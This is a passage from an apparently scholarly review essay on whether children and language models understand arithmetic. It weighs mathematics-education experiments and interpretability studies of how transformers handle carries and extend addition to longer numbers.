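Part of the large gap between 5.9 and 1.7 may come from the choice of procedure. Adding the two unmatched numbers works only when some number appears on both sides, and in four of the ten problems none did. This can't explain the whole gap, because the procedure would have worked on the other six with small changes, and the children taught it averaged fewer than two right in all. The concept lesson also came close to giving a method, since "make both sides add up to the same amount" is nearly an instruction. Rittle-Johnson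 and Alibali acknowledge that more abstract teaching might not have worked as well.

The evidence that learning a procedure improves conceptual knowledge is weaker than the table suggests. When the researchers left out ratings of the method taught in the procedure lesson, the procedure group got slightly worse at judging methods, by 0.26 on a scale from −2 to 2, while the concept group still improved by 0.54. The procedure group had mostly learned that the method it was taught was good. For the questions about equality, the researchers combined the two taught groups and compared them with the untaught group, so the result doesn't establish that the procedure lesson had an effect by itself.

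Of the 27 children who could already solve the equations at the start of the study, only 30% could give a proper definition of the equals sign, compared with 19% of those who couldn't solve them. The children who could solve the equations understood more on average, especially when judging methods, but many had only part of the concept.

### When practice builds understanding

Better evidence that practising procedures can lead to conceptual knowledge comes from an experiment by Canobi, described in a 2015 review by Rittle-Johnson and colleagues. Primary school children had nine ten-minute sessions. One group solved arithmetic problems ordered to bring out the underlying principles, with related sums near each other. A second group solved the same problems in random order, and a third did something unrelated to mathematics. The first group gained both procedural and conceptual knowledge.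 The second gained a little procedural knowledge but no conceptual knowledge.

Since both arithmetic groups did the same sums, the amount of practice can't explain the difference. Practice seems to build understanding by letting the learner notice patterns, as when 5 + 8 comes straight after 8 + 5, and not simply by making the steps automatic.

Studies that follow children over time also fit the iterative account. Schneider, Rittle-Johnson and Star tested two samples of middle school students, of 228 and 304, on equations before and after several lessons. The first sample had been taught very little about the topic beforehand, and the second had been taught more. To reduce the effect of poor tests, the researchers combined several measures of each kind of knowledge and used only what the measures had in common. In both samples, students who began with more conceptual knowledge later gained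 more procedural knowledge, and an equally strong relationship ran from initial procedural knowledge to later conceptual gains. Each kind of knowledge also contributed separately to flexibility, defined as knowing several methods and choosing well between them.

The review lists similar results for counting, whole numbers, decimals and fractions. In one study, knowledge of fraction procedures in the fourth school year predicted knowledge of fraction concepts in the fifth, and earlier knowledge of concepts also predicted later knowledge of procedures. These studies show that one kind of knowledge predicts the other, but not that it produces the other, since a child who is quick or keen might improve at both for that reason alone. Together with the practice experiment, though, they make it hard to maintain that the two are independent or that concepts influence procedures but not the reverse.

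In a randomized trial with 180 American second-graders, *Improving conceptual and procedural knowledge* (2016) compared two lessons of similar length on equality. One went over the concept twice, and the other covered the concept and a procedure. The children taught only the concept retained more conceptual and procedural knowledge. It made no difference whether children tried problems before or after the teaching. In this single lesson, a few minutes were better spent repeating the concept than teaching a procedure, but the trial doesn't show that children can do without procedures.

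Over a longer course, mixing lessons on concepts and procedures may be better. The 2015 review describes sixth-graders who took six computer lessons on decimals. Some had all the lessons on place value before any on adding and subtracting, while others alternated. Those who alternated learned the concepts just as well and the procedures better. The review found no study that compared teaching concepts first with teaching procedures first.

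### From children to machines

Correct work is weak evidence of understanding in any learner, whether Benny or a language model. But with the right kind of practice, a learner who starts with only a procedure can come to understand the concept. The evidence for this comes from children, and it does not show whether training a network on many sums has the same effect.

The tests may not be valid for language models, because they depend on the task being new to the learner. Researchers know roughly what a ten-year-old has seen in school. A language model's training data may include thousands of explanations of carrying and of the equals sign, lists of common subtraction errors, and the research papers from which the test questions come. "Explain why we carry the 1" may therefore be a very familiar task for a model. Schneider and colleagues point out that the same task can test conceptual knowledge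 in a beginner and procedural knowledge in someone with more experience.

Even in children, performance on one conceptual test is a limited guide to performance on another. Rittle-Johnson and Alibali found a correlation of 0.37 between answering questions about equality and judging methods, so scores on one task accounted for only about 14% of the variation in scores on the other. They could still argue that both tasks measured something real, because children who could solve the equations did better on each. The same relationships may not hold in a language model, because, as Queloz and Beckmann argue, separate mechanisms may produce the explanation and the sum.

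Errors can also mislead testers. Crooks and Alibali note that young children sometimes fail a conceptual task because they lack the words for it, not the concept. A model has the vocabulary, but it may misread a long number because of how the software splits it into tokens, and a tester could mistake that error for ignorance of place value.

Testers can address some of these problems by inventing a faulty method that no textbook describes and seeing whether a model finds the fault, or by including cases like 5 − 3 = 3 − 5, where a familiar principle fails. Researchers have begun to give models tests of this kind. Testers can also ask a model the same question many times in different forms, which would tire or teach a child. Varying the question can expose a faulty rule, as when Benny's rule for placing the decimal point looked sound in multiplication but failed when Erlwanger asked him to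 add.

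## Whether the network works out carries

The accounts of how models add disagree first about whether the model works out carries. On small sums, a model can avoid carries by combining the last digit of the sum with a rough estimate of its size. But the estimate must be within about five of the sum however long the numbers are, and for ten-digit numbers that means an error of less than one part in a hundred million.

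A model that works out one digit at a time doesn't need such a precise estimate, but it does need carries. Suppose it writes the answer to 147 + 256 from the left:

- Hundreds: 1 + 2 = 3, plus a carry if the tens produce one.
- Tens: 4 + 5 = 9, which produces a carry only if one comes in from the units.
- Units: 7 + 6 = 13, which sends a carry to the tens.

The tens therefore come to 10 and the hundreds to 4, which gives 403. In a longer sum, the first digit can depend on a column any number of places away, as long as the columns between them each add up to 9. A model that is always right must therefore use information from the far end of the carry chain before it writes the first digit, whatever its method.

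Long chains are rare, though, so a model could get most sums right by looking only a short way along.

### Looking one column ahead

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, argue that models look exactly one column ahead. In their rule, the model adds the digits of the next column to the right, which gives a total t, and ignores everything beyond it. The carry out of that column is then one of two values:

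$$\left\lfloor \frac{t}{10} \right\rfloor \quad \text{or} \quad \left\lfloor \frac{t + c_{max}}{10} \right\rfloor$$

The brackets mean rounding down, and c_max is the largest possible carry into the column, which is 1 for a sum of two numbers. If the two values differ, the model picks one at random. For 147 + 293, t is 13 and both values are 1, so the carry is certain. For 147 + 256, t is 9 and the values are 0 and 1, so the model has an even chance of starting its answer with a 3.

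The uncertain cases become more common as more numbers are added together. With four numbers, c_max is 3, so a column total of 17 could produce a carry of 1 or 2. Baeumel and colleagues calculate that accuracy on the first digit should fall from 97.4% with two numbers to 54% with eleven.

Their calculation treats every column total as equally likely, but two digits add up to 9 in ten ways and to 18 in only one. With random digits, the rule yields only a guess in about 10% of sums of two numbers, 20% of sums of three, and so on, and half the guesses are right. The table compares both predictions with how often two models that write one digit per token got the first digit right on three-digit numbers, with one solved example in the prompt.

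| Numbers added | Prediction, all totals equally likely | Prediction, random digits | Gemma-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.4% | 95% | 98.0% | 97.5% |
| 3 | 92.8% | 90% | 96.5% | 93.8% |
| 4 | 87.8% | 85% | 90.7% | 81.4% |
| 5 | 82.6% | 80% | 83.9% | 70.8% |

Baeumel and colleagues take the close fit as evidence that the models use the rule. The general decline fits, but Gemma did better than both predictions throughout, and Mistral did worse than both with four or more numbers. Short lookahead can't be the only problem, because Gemma got only 73% of units digits right with four numbers, and the units digit needs no lookahead.

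A more direct test used sums of two numbers, sorted by where the carries fall. When the tens did not add up to 9, both models got the hundreds digit right at least 99% of the time. When the tens did add up to 9, Mistral got it right in 77% of sums with a carry from the units and 71% of sums without one. Gemma's figures were 81% and 86%. The mistakes fall where the rule predicts, which is good evidence that these models have trouble with chains. But a model that ignored the units would have got only 50% of these sums right. The match with 97.4% is therefore partly luck, because sums that call for a guess are about twice as common as the calculation assumes, but the models get far fewer of them wrong than they would by guessing.

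Llama-3-8B, which writes a three-digit answer as one token, got all of these chain sums right. Baeumel and colleagues then gave it six-digit numbers, which it writes as two tokens. In sums like 111,382 + 111,634 = 223,016, a carry starts in the tens, passes through the hundreds and changes the last digit of the first token. Llama's accuracy on that digit dropped sharply. It seems able to follow a chain within the token it is writing, but has trouble with one that starts in the next token.

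### A carry as a rounded estimate

If models neither ignore the distant columns nor take full account of them, they may be estimating. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, propose that a model keeps a continuous quantity, which they call the carry potential, and rounds it down to get the carry:

$$\Phi = \frac{r_1}{10} + \frac{r_2}{100} + \frac{r_3}{1000} + \dots$$

Here r₁ is the total of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ is the total in the column after that, and so on. The formula always gives the right carry if it is calculated exactly. For the hundreds column of 147 + 256, it gives 0.9 + 0.13 = 1.03, which rounds down to 1. For 147 + 252, it gives 0.99, which rounds down to 0.

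Wen and colleagues suppose that the model's version of Φ contains random error with standard deviation σ. If δ is the part of Φ after the decimal point, the chance of a wrong carry is

$$Q\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right) + Q\left(\frac{1-\delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Q(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds z. Errors should therefore cluster where Φ is close to a whole number.

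They tested this on Alibaba's Qwen3-4B with 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. The error rate did peak when Φ was near a whole number, and the formula fitted best with σ at about 0.05, explaining about 80% of the variation. With that much noise, a model would get the carry wrong 27% of the time when Φ is 1.03 and 42% of the time when it is 0.99, but almost never when it is 1.40. σ rose to 0.12 for sums of four numbers and 0.25 for sums of five.

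The formula also predicts errors better than one-column lookahead does on the chain sums that Baeumel and colleagues tested. For random sums of two numbers whose tens add up to 9, a σ of 0.05 gives an error rate of about 27%, compared with 26% for Mistral and about 17% for Gemma. The comparison is rough because the noise level comes from a different model and harder sums. The estimate would also sometimes be wrong when the next column adds up to exactly 10. One-column lookahead always gets this case right, but the close-carry errors of larger models include such cases.

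Wen and colleagues also recorded the activity in the model's last layer just before it wrote the fifth digit of each answer, and projected it onto a two-dimensional map. The points formed ten groups, one for each possible next digit. Within each group, they separated into bands according to the incoming carry, which can be 0, 1 or 2 when three numbers are added. For example, a 4 from a column total of 3 and a carry of 1 sat apart from a 4 with no carry. Wrong answers mostly lay in the gaps between neighbouring groups, and in one test 93% of the errors at this position were off by one.

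The grouping by digit is unsurprising, since the last layer's activity directly determines the next token. The bands are more informative because the model doesn't need to distinguish one 4 from another to output the digit.

The researchers also trained one probe to read the column's own total and another to read Φ. When the two readings did not fit the digit the model was about to write, they replaced that digit. This raised the share of correct digits from 86.3% to 89.6%. In a stricter version of the method, they replaced each reading in turn with its true value. The share of correct digits was 90.5% with the true column total and 96.0% with the true carry, so the carry estimate was the weaker of the two.

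### Reading a carry

Probes find carries in Llama too. Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, trained a separate probe on each of the 32 layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, always at the last token of the question. Yan describes four stages:

1. By about layer 14, probes can tell the form of the question, such as whether the larger number comes first.
2. Between layers 14 and 19, carries and the total become readable, both with close to 100% accuracy.
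3. In later layers, especially after layer 28, the separate digits of the answer become clearest.
4. Between layers 23 and 31, the right answer first becomes the model's top choice for the next token.

Yan takes this order, which looks like a calculation, as support for computation over memorization. But probes can read the carries and the total at about the same depth, so the order doesn't show that the model used the carries to get the total. The probes' high accuracy doesn't show that they found carry chains either. A probe that checked only whether the tens digits add up to ten or more, ignoring any carry from the units, would still be right about the carry into the hundreds in about 95% of random sums.

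A more serious problem is that a probe can do arithmetic of its own. Suppose the network's activity records only the digits of the two numbers, each as a quantity along some direction. A linear probe could still work out a carry, even one at the end of a chain, by checking whether a weighted sum of those quantities passes a threshold. The probe would then detect carries that the network had never computed. The same problem applies to the probe for the carry potential, which is itself a weighted sum of digits. Yan acknowledges that the probes show only what someone could decode from the network, and that finding out what it uses requires interventions.

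A decisive intervention would change only the carry. The next digit of the answer should then go up or down by one, and digits that don't depend on that carry should stay the same. As a control, the researcher should also copy activity between two sums with the same carry, which should not change the digit.

### Small networks that carry

Researchers have met this standard in small networks trained only on arithmetic. The first of these networks had a limited rule. Quirke and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, took apart a network with one layer and three attention heads that adds five-digit numbers, the one that fails on rare sums like 77778 + 22222. It works out each middle digit of the answer separately, just before writing it. One head looks at the digit's own column, another at the next column to the right, and the third at the column after that. The network then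 adds up:

- the total of the digit's own column
- 1 if the next column adds up to ten or more
- 1 if the next column adds up to exactly 9 and the one after it to ten or more

The last digit of the result goes into the answer. This rule gets 147 + 256 right because the chain of carries passes through only one column. On 445 + 555 = 1000, the thousands digit depends on a carry three columns away, so the rule gives 0 instead of 1. Switching off the head for the digit's own column did by far the most damage on sums without carries, as the account predicts. Quirke and Barez suggested that the network combines the three results by looking them up in a memorized table of 60 cases, but they had not tested this.

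The limit came from the size of the network and its training. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, trained 46 networks, mostly with two or three layers, and made carry chains and other hard cases much more common in the training data. Of these, 29 made fewer than ten mistakes in a million test problems. The researchers worked out from the networks' activity how they treat each column:

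| Column total | What the network records |
|---|---|
| 8 or less | no carry |
| 9 | uncertain |
| 10 or more | carry |

To resolve an uncertain column, the network takes the value of the next column to the right, or of the one after that if the next is uncertain too. The units column is never uncertain because no carry can enter it. In 555 + 448, the hundreds and tens are both uncertain because each adds up to 9. The units add up to 13, which sends a carry through both columns, so the answer, 1003, starts with a 1. This rule covers chains of any length, though each network handles only numbers of the size it trained on.

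Quirke and colleagues tested the account by intervening in four of the networks. When they copied in activity from a sum that differed only in the deciding carry, only the answer digit that depended on that carry changed. Copying from a sum with the same carry did not change it. When they moved the carry signal gradually from one value to the other, the answer switched abruptly. In a five-digit network, they also switched off everything except the parts they had identified, 48 out of 152. The network kept 94% of its accuracy, but it kept none when they left on a random set of 48 parts instead.

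Several attention heads deliver the same carry, and the researchers could not show that any one of them picks out the column that determines it. They also do not claim that large language models work this way. In *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, Kruthoff (2024) found a similar division of labour in other small networks, where the first layer adds the digits and the second handles the carries. He reports only "suggestive evidence" of it in three language models with about seven billion parameters.

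The small networks also suggest that a noisy estimate might come from incomplete training. Wen and colleagues examined two of them, one before its training was complete and one after. The incompletely trained network had the same bridges between groups as Qwen3-4B, and its errors peaked where Φ was near a whole number. In the fully trained network, the groups had separated. Addition is a tiny part of a general language model's training, so such a model may remain at the earlier stage.

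### Changing a carry in a large model

The views of model arithmetic predict different results for such an intervention in a language model. If the model follows the column method but makes slips, each column should have a carry signal that works the same way whatever the digits are. Copying that signal from one sum to another should raise the next digit by one, and if that digit was 9, it should become 0 and the following column should also go up by one. If the model uses a bag of heuristics, copying some neurons' activity might turn 393 into 403, but no single signal would have the same effect in other sums.

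A model that adds on circles may have no separate carry within a token that researchers could change. On the circle of period 100, the answer's position already includes any ten carried from the units. The model would need a separate carry signal only for sums that span several tokens. A model that imitates worked answers needn't have a carry signal at all. The view from mathematics education is compatible with either result, because a model can pass on carries without understanding them.

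So far nobody has cleanly changed a carry by intervening inside a large model. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel and colleagues tried to do so in Llama3-8B, using the groups of neurons they had found for single digits. They ran the model on 347 + 231 = 578 and replaced the activity of the units group with its activity from 347 + 415 = 762, where the units add up to 12. If the units group also handled the carry, the answer should have become 582. Instead the model shifted mostly towards 572, which has the new units digit but no carry. After a similar swap of the tens group, the model favoured 528 over 628.

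Baeumel and colleagues conclude that separate mechanisms probably handle carries. That is plausible, partly because they picked the neurons using only sums without carries, so the groups may leave out the neurons that handle them. But Llama may also work out each digit in parallel, as the small networks of Quirke and Barez do. The tens group would then get its carry directly from the digits in the question, and changing the units group would not affect it. The result is therefore evidence against a carry passing from one group to the next, but it doesn't show whether Llama computes carries at all.

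Wen and colleagues came closer to changing the output as a carry would. They found the direction in Qwen3-4B's last layer that leads from states where the model writes 4 with a carry of 1 to states where it writes 5 with a carry of 2. Pushing the activity along this direction turned a 4 into a 5, and pushing it back did the reverse. Borderline states flipped with a smaller push than secure ones, as expected if the model uses a noisy estimate. However, the two kinds of state differ in the digit as well as the carry, so a push towards "5" in the last layer would make the model write 5 even if it had no effect on any carry. A better test would change the carry in an earlier layer and let the model work out the digit. Dalton's carry interventions, on a model that writes out its steps, did not succeed either.

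Even a successful intervention might work only for some sums. Sun, Sun and Shepard (2024), in *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models*, measured which attention heads matter when Google's small model Gemma-2-2b adds two numbers, for every combination of lengths from one to eight digits. The important heads differed between sums of two numbers of equal length, sums with a single-digit number, and all other sums. A carry signal found in sums of two three-digit numbers might therefore be missing when the model adds 45,457 and 568.

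## Whether skill learned on short numbers extends to long ones

A model that uses different attention heads for sums of different lengths, as Gemma-2-2b does, may add short numbers well and still fail on longer ones. A general algorithm would work at any length, so long sums can help test whether a model has learned one. The results are hard to interpret for a commercial model, because outsiders can't check whether its training data included thousands of 60-digit sums or none.

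Researchers train small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, from scratch on sums up to a certain length, then test them on longer ones. Success on the longer sums is called length generalization. In a typical study, *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) trained networks on 30 million sums of up to 40 digits and tested them on 1,000 sums at each length up to 100. The networks had to write the answer directly, and an answer with even one wrong digit counted as wrong. The training data contained no sums longer than 40 digits, so memorized answers can't explain success on the longer ones.

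Early results were poor. Zhou, Alon and colleagues report that no study before theirs had got models to handle numbers more than 1.5 times as long as those in training, and that one had only got from 10 digits to 11.

### Four causes of failure

Many transformers attach a learned code to each position in the text. A sum of two 40-digit numbers, with its answer, takes up about 120 tokens at one token per digit. If no training example is longer than that, the code for position 200 keeps its random starting values. One remedy is to start each training example at a random position, so that every code gets some training. Another is a position code called FIRE. Roughly, it expresses the distance between two tokens as a fraction of the text so far, on a logarithmic scale, so the values stay between 0 and 1 however long the text gets.

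Training a network on every position isn't enough for it to handle longer sums. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) did this in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, and their networks still did no better than chance on sums five or more tokens longer than those in training.

A second cause is that the digits the network has to match get farther apart as the numbers get longer. In 653 + 049, the two units digits are four tokens apart. In a sum of two 100-digit numbers they are 101 apart, much farther than in any sum a network sees when it is trained on ten-digit numbers. When Zhou, Alon and colleagues tested such networks on 11-digit sums, the networks often added digits next to the right ones, much like the misalignment errors that Bie and colleagues found in commercial models. Index hints help by putting a letter before each digit, so that 42 + 39 = 81 becomes a4b2 + a3b9 = a8b1 and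 the network can match digits by their letters. Without these hints, none of the four position codes in the study extended beyond 40 digits.

The order in which a network writes the digits of its answer also matters. If it writes them backwards, it doesn't have to look ahead for carries, because each digit depends only on one pair of digits and the carry from the pair before. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues compared the two orders, using index hints in both. On random sums, where long carry chains are rare, networks using either order extended to longer numbers. On sums such as 381 + 619 = 1000, where the carry travels the full length, the forward-writing networks failed, but most backward-writing networks were perfect at 50 digits once they had trained on numbers of more than 40 digits.

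The forward-writing networks' training had also done little to teach them about long chains. When the researchers made all chain lengths equally common in training, these networks generalized to longer numbers too. *NCPU* (2026) reports a similar result for a network of identical cells that adds binary numbers. The network's accuracy fell as the test numbers got longer if no carry in training had to pass through an intermediate position, but length made little difference once training included that step. This is the only one of the four causes in which the network lacks part of the rule for adding.

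### Position codes built for addition

In 2024, two groups dealt with the matching problem by changing the position codes themselves. Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Position Coupling*, gave digits in the same column the same position number. For 653 + 049, with the answer written backwards as 2070, the numbering might be:

| | Thousands | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First number | | 6 at position 6 | 5 at position 7 | 3 at position 8 |
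| Second number | | 0 at position 6 | 4 at position 7 | 9 at position 8 |
| Answer | 0 at position 5 | 7 at position 6 | 0 at position 7 | 2 at position 8 |

The starting position number varies at random in training. The network finds the digits it needs by matching position numbers, which works the same way at any length. Cho and colleagues proved that, with this numbering, a transformer with one layer and two attention heads can add numbers whose length grows exponentially with the size of its token embeddings.

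*Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (McLeish, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) describes Abacus embeddings, which number each digit by its place within its own number. The researchers write all the numbers backwards so that units line up with units. In training, the numbering starts anywhere from 1 to 100. Training on numbers of up to 20 digits therefore covers positions up to about 120, and the network succeeded at adding numbers of up to about 120 digits.

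| Study | Help given | Trained up to | Tested at | Sums entirely right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou, Alon and colleagues | Backward digits, index hints, FIRE | 40 digits | 100 digits | over 98% (best of 10 runs) |
| McLeish and colleagues | Backward digits, Abacus embeddings | 20 digits | 100 digits | up to 99% (average of 3 runs) |
| Cho and colleagues | Backward answer, position coupling | 30 digits | 200 digits | over 95% (median of 8 runs) |

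McLeish and colleagues got 92.9% of longer sums right with a standard transformer and 99.1% when they also reused layers and fed the question back in at each layer. For their results, Cho and colleagues picked the saved version of each network that did best on 200-digit sums, so long sums influenced the selection even though the networks never trained on them.

Both methods build in a person's knowledge that units go with units, so the network has to learn digit sums and carries but not how to line up the columns. The same help may be of little use on other tasks. When McLeish and colleagues trained networks to sort lists of numbers, then tested them with both the lists and the numbers three times as long, every position code they tried scored below 5%. They didn't test ordinary language.

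Without such help, models can still fail on longer numbers. In *Rational Transductors* (2026), a standard transformer trained on sums of 10 to 40 digits got none right at 100 digits. A version with an added component that tracks a state, such as the current carry, learned the exact carry rule.

### Which algorithms transformers learn readily

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues wanted to explain why transformers extend some skills and not others. They used RASP, a programming language for describing computations that a transformer can perform. It has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Their own version, RASP-L, also rules out most arithmetic on positions, such as finding the middle of a text. They conjecture that a transformer will probably extend a skill to longer inputs if three conditions hold:

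1. A single transformer could do the task at every length.
2. A simple RASP-L program does the task.
3. The training examples are varied enough that no shorter program fits them and then fails on other inputs.

The idea is that a network tends to learn the shortest program that fits its training data. A short program can copy a list without repeats by finding the last symbol written and copying the one after it. Networks trained on such lists of up to 40 symbols copied lists of 50 perfectly. If symbols repeat, this program fails because the last symbol written may appear in several places, and the networks failed too. Ordinary addition requires arithmetic on positions to match the columns. Index hints remove that requirement, and writing the answer backwards shortens the program further.

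The conjecture was a good guide to which changes would help. But the researchers don't claim that a trained network contains the program, and failing to find a short program for a task doesn't prove that none exists.

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, turned the idea into a theorem about an idealized learner. This learner is given the correct output for every input up to length n/2 and chooses one of the simplest transformers that match those outputs. If the task needs only limited information about position, such as which tokens are adjacent, then for large enough n the chosen transformer will be right on every input up to length n.

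Addition isn't a task of this kind, because it requires too much information to pass from one part of the text to another. Suppose Alice has the first half of the text and Bob has the second. For tasks covered by the guarantee, Alice can tell Bob everything he needs in a message whose length grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. But if Alice's half is one number and Bob's number is zero, the answer is Alice's number, so she has to send every digit. Going from 100 digits to 1,000 makes her message ten times longer, while the logarithm grows by only half. A transformer that adds longer and longer numbers must therefore grow in some other way, for example by using more layers or greater numerical precision.

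The theorem doesn't show that a transformer trained on 40 digits must fail at 100. It also assumes ordinary position codes, so it doesn't apply to position coupling, which provides the matching from outside. Still, its predictions held up when Huang and colleagues trained real transformers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of 101 to 150. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls this framework the most predictive one its authors know of, but notes that there is no general way to compute how long the training examples must be.

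### The same training, a different result

A theory about tasks can't explain why two networks with the same training turn out differently. Zhou, Alon and colleagues trained ten networks on the same sums in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. All ten were perfect up to 40 digits, but at 100 digits their accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to almost zero. Changing the order of the training sums also changed the outcome, and a single network could get better or worse at long sums during training while its accuracy on short ones stayed the same. The 98% in the table is the accuracy of the best of ten networks, and a typical one did worse.

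Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, looked inside networks that had diverged in this way. Their two-layer transformers all learned to sort lists of 16 numbers with perfect accuracy. Depending on the starting weights, some used attention in both layers and others needed it only in the first. Only the first type sorted longer lists almost perfectly.

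The networks that failed on long lists also failed on some short ones. They couldn't sort consecutive numbers such as 41, 42 and 43, which rarely appear together in a short random list but become common as the list fills more of the available range. Testing the networks on these rare short lists would have revealed the problem without any long lists. Sums with long carry chains may provide a similar test for addition.

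Wrong answers to long sums may be only slightly wrong. Zhou, Alon and colleagues found that, excluding two networks that got almost nothing right, over 90% of the wrong answers to 100-digit sums had just one wrong digit. Errors were about as common with carries as without. If errors are independent, a network that gets 99.5% of digits right will get only about 60% of 100-digit sums entirely right, even though it has clearly learned something that works on numbers longer than any it trained on.

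### A failure that unfolds in stages

In *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, Shintani (2026) separated several causes of failure on longer numbers in a very small transformer. Shintani trained it on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, written with leading zeros, as in 49+07=056. These sums include every pair of digits, both with and without an incoming carry, so the training data covered every column calculation required for longer numbers.

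The model got 92% of the two-digit sums right. Shintani then gave it the same sums with an extra zero in front of each number, as in 049+007=0056, and accuracy fell to 0.08%. Adding sums in this longer layout to the training data raised accuracy on it to 44%, but accuracy on the original layout fell to 59%.

The next fault was that the network had learned to treat the answer's hundreds digit as a signal that the tens had produced a carry. In a sum of two-digit numbers, that digit is always 0 or 1, and it is 1 exactly when the tens carry, but this rule fails for 201 + 760. Examples aimed at this fault made the network favour the true digit, while the same amount of extra ordinary data didn't. The network still got fewer than 5% of real three-digit sums right, because it now often combined the correct upper digits with the wrong lower ones.

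Training on lower digits together with the correct upper digits raised accuracy to between 54% and 70%, depending on the carries involved. In a slightly larger network, at least 95% of the errors that followed correct upper digits were in the tens digit alone. A final set of examples aimed at those errors raised accuracy on sums of 1,000 or more from 66% to 82%.

Simplified versions of position coupling and digit-based codes didn't help networks get whole answers right in the new layout. This seems to conflict with the results of Cho and colleagues, but their networks trained on numbers of many lengths, while Shintani's trained on only one. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues found that networks trained to count on sequences of a single length didn't generalize to other lengths at all. A good position code may help only if the training data also vary in length.

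Shintani's final networks needed help to extend their two-digit skill, since each repair added examples chosen for a particular fault. But the experiment does show that a single score on longer numbers is weak evidence of why a network fails. A score near zero could mean that a leading zero disrupted the network's calculation or that the network had learned the hundreds column incorrectly, and these faults need different repairs.

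### Borrowing length from another task

General language models learn many tasks at once, and skill at one may help with another. In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on backward addition of up to 16 digits and on two related tasks of up to 32 digits. In one task the network added each column without carrying, and in the other it only marked where carries occurred. Networks trained on addition alone failed soon after 16 digits, while the best of those trained on all three tasks could add numbers of up to about 32 digits.

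Addition didn't extend to longer numbers when the longer task was only to copy the first number, so seeing longer text wasn't enough. The successful pair of tasks comes close to teaching 32-digit addition, since together they give the column sums and the carries. Practice at longer subtraction also helped, which is more convincing because subtraction needs borrowing instead of carrying.

These networks used rotary position codes, which are common in general language models and don't mark which digits share a column. However, the effect varied with the starting weights, and accuracy stayed low beyond 32 digits. The networks extended their skill to the length of the related tasks but did not learn to add numbers of any length.

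Cai and colleagues also took saved versions of SmolLM-360M, a small language model, from different points in its training on ordinary text and code. They trained each version on backward addition, which the model could hardly do beforehand. Later versions extended better to longer sums, so general training seems to help with length. The researchers suggest that training on natural language gives a model general tendencies that carry over to new tasks, but their experiment doesn't identify which part of the training data is responsible.

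### Networks built to add exactly

Other researchers have given up the standard transformer to get exact addition. In *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2025) built a network that reads one square of a grid at a time, writes a symbol and moves to a neighbouring square. It learned from recordings of another program's moves, without access to that program's internal state. After training on 225 decimal sums of up to three digits, it made no errors in tests of up to 2,450 digits. Testing stopped there because the computer ran out of memory.

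The training data helped the model by showing every step and including all pairs of three-digit numbers made of one repeated digit, such as 777 + 222. Papazov and colleagues had noticed that repeated digits make the hardest tests. They report that an earlier system, the Neural GPU, could add random binary numbers of 2,000 digits but failed on some highly regular sums only a few digits long. Testing on random numbers of any length would have missed these failures.

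A later study, *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026), extended this approach to 5,000 digits, again training on sums of at most three digits. Adding two 5,000-digit numbers made entirely of nines took about 50 million steps. Success still varied with the training schedule. The study also presents false adding programs that reproduce every step of the training examples, so the examples alone don't force a network to learn the right rule. This is an instance of Kripke's problem. Something about the training method must favour the right rule over the false ones.

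Wei (2026), in *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks*, built a network that applies one small rule at every position and repeats it until nothing changes. After training on 16-digit sums, it reached 100% accuracy on million-digit sums. Wei argues that addition has no exceptions, so any accuracy below 100% proves that a network hasn't learned the rule at all.

Requiring a perfect score is too strict, because it treats a network that gets one digit in a hundred wrong like one that guesses. A perfect score also doesn't prove that a network has learned the rule, and Papazov and colleagues point out that no general procedure can decide whether two programs of the kind they study always behave alike.

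### What would count for each view

A network that fails on longer numbers may still have a rule for adding. It may fail because it can't find the right digits, as when Shintani's network failed on familiar sums with an extra zero. Researchers can test this by indicating which digits to match, for example with index hints, and checking whether the errors remain. Success with position coupling doesn't show that a general model would find the same method, because a general model has to learn from text which digits belong together. The following results would be more informative, provided that researchers know what lengths the model trained on.

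| View | Results on longer numbers that would support it |
|---|---|
| The model combines heuristics | Accuracy depends on whether the values fall in familiar ranges, and falls outside them even when the columns are easy to match |
| The model adds on circles | Accuracy holds up to the largest number the circles can represent, then drops, and new circles appear when training extends the range |
| The model knows the column method but slips | Most wrong answers have a few scattered wrong digits, and there are fewer of them when the model has less to keep track of |
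| The model imitates worked examples | Familiar sums fail in a new layout, and help with matching the digits makes no difference |

The best evidence for a general algorithm would be a model that learned from ordinary text and short sums, with no special position codes, and then correctly added much longer numbers. The model would have to succeed on long carry chains and repeated digits as well as random sums, and training would have to produce the same result from many different starting weights. None of the transformers described above has done this.

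Even that result would be evidence only of procedural knowledge, which a pocket calculator also has.

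## Whether worked steps are copied or computed

Column addition is manageable for a person because no single step is hard, and the same should be true of a model that writes out its working. A model trained on worked examples might therefore learn the procedure, much as VanLehn thought pupils do, or it might learn only what working looks like. Even a model that writes correct working may get its answer another way. Claude, for example, described carrying the 1 in 36 + 59 but had used a different method to get the answer.

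### Fragments of earlier calculations

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, argued that models solve such problems by matching fragments of calculations they have already seen. At the time, GPT-4 got only 59% of multiplications of two three-digit numbers right. To test whether lack of practice was the reason, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications with answers, which covered most possible problems up to sizes such as three digits by three. They fine-tuned another version on problems with every step of long multiplication written out.

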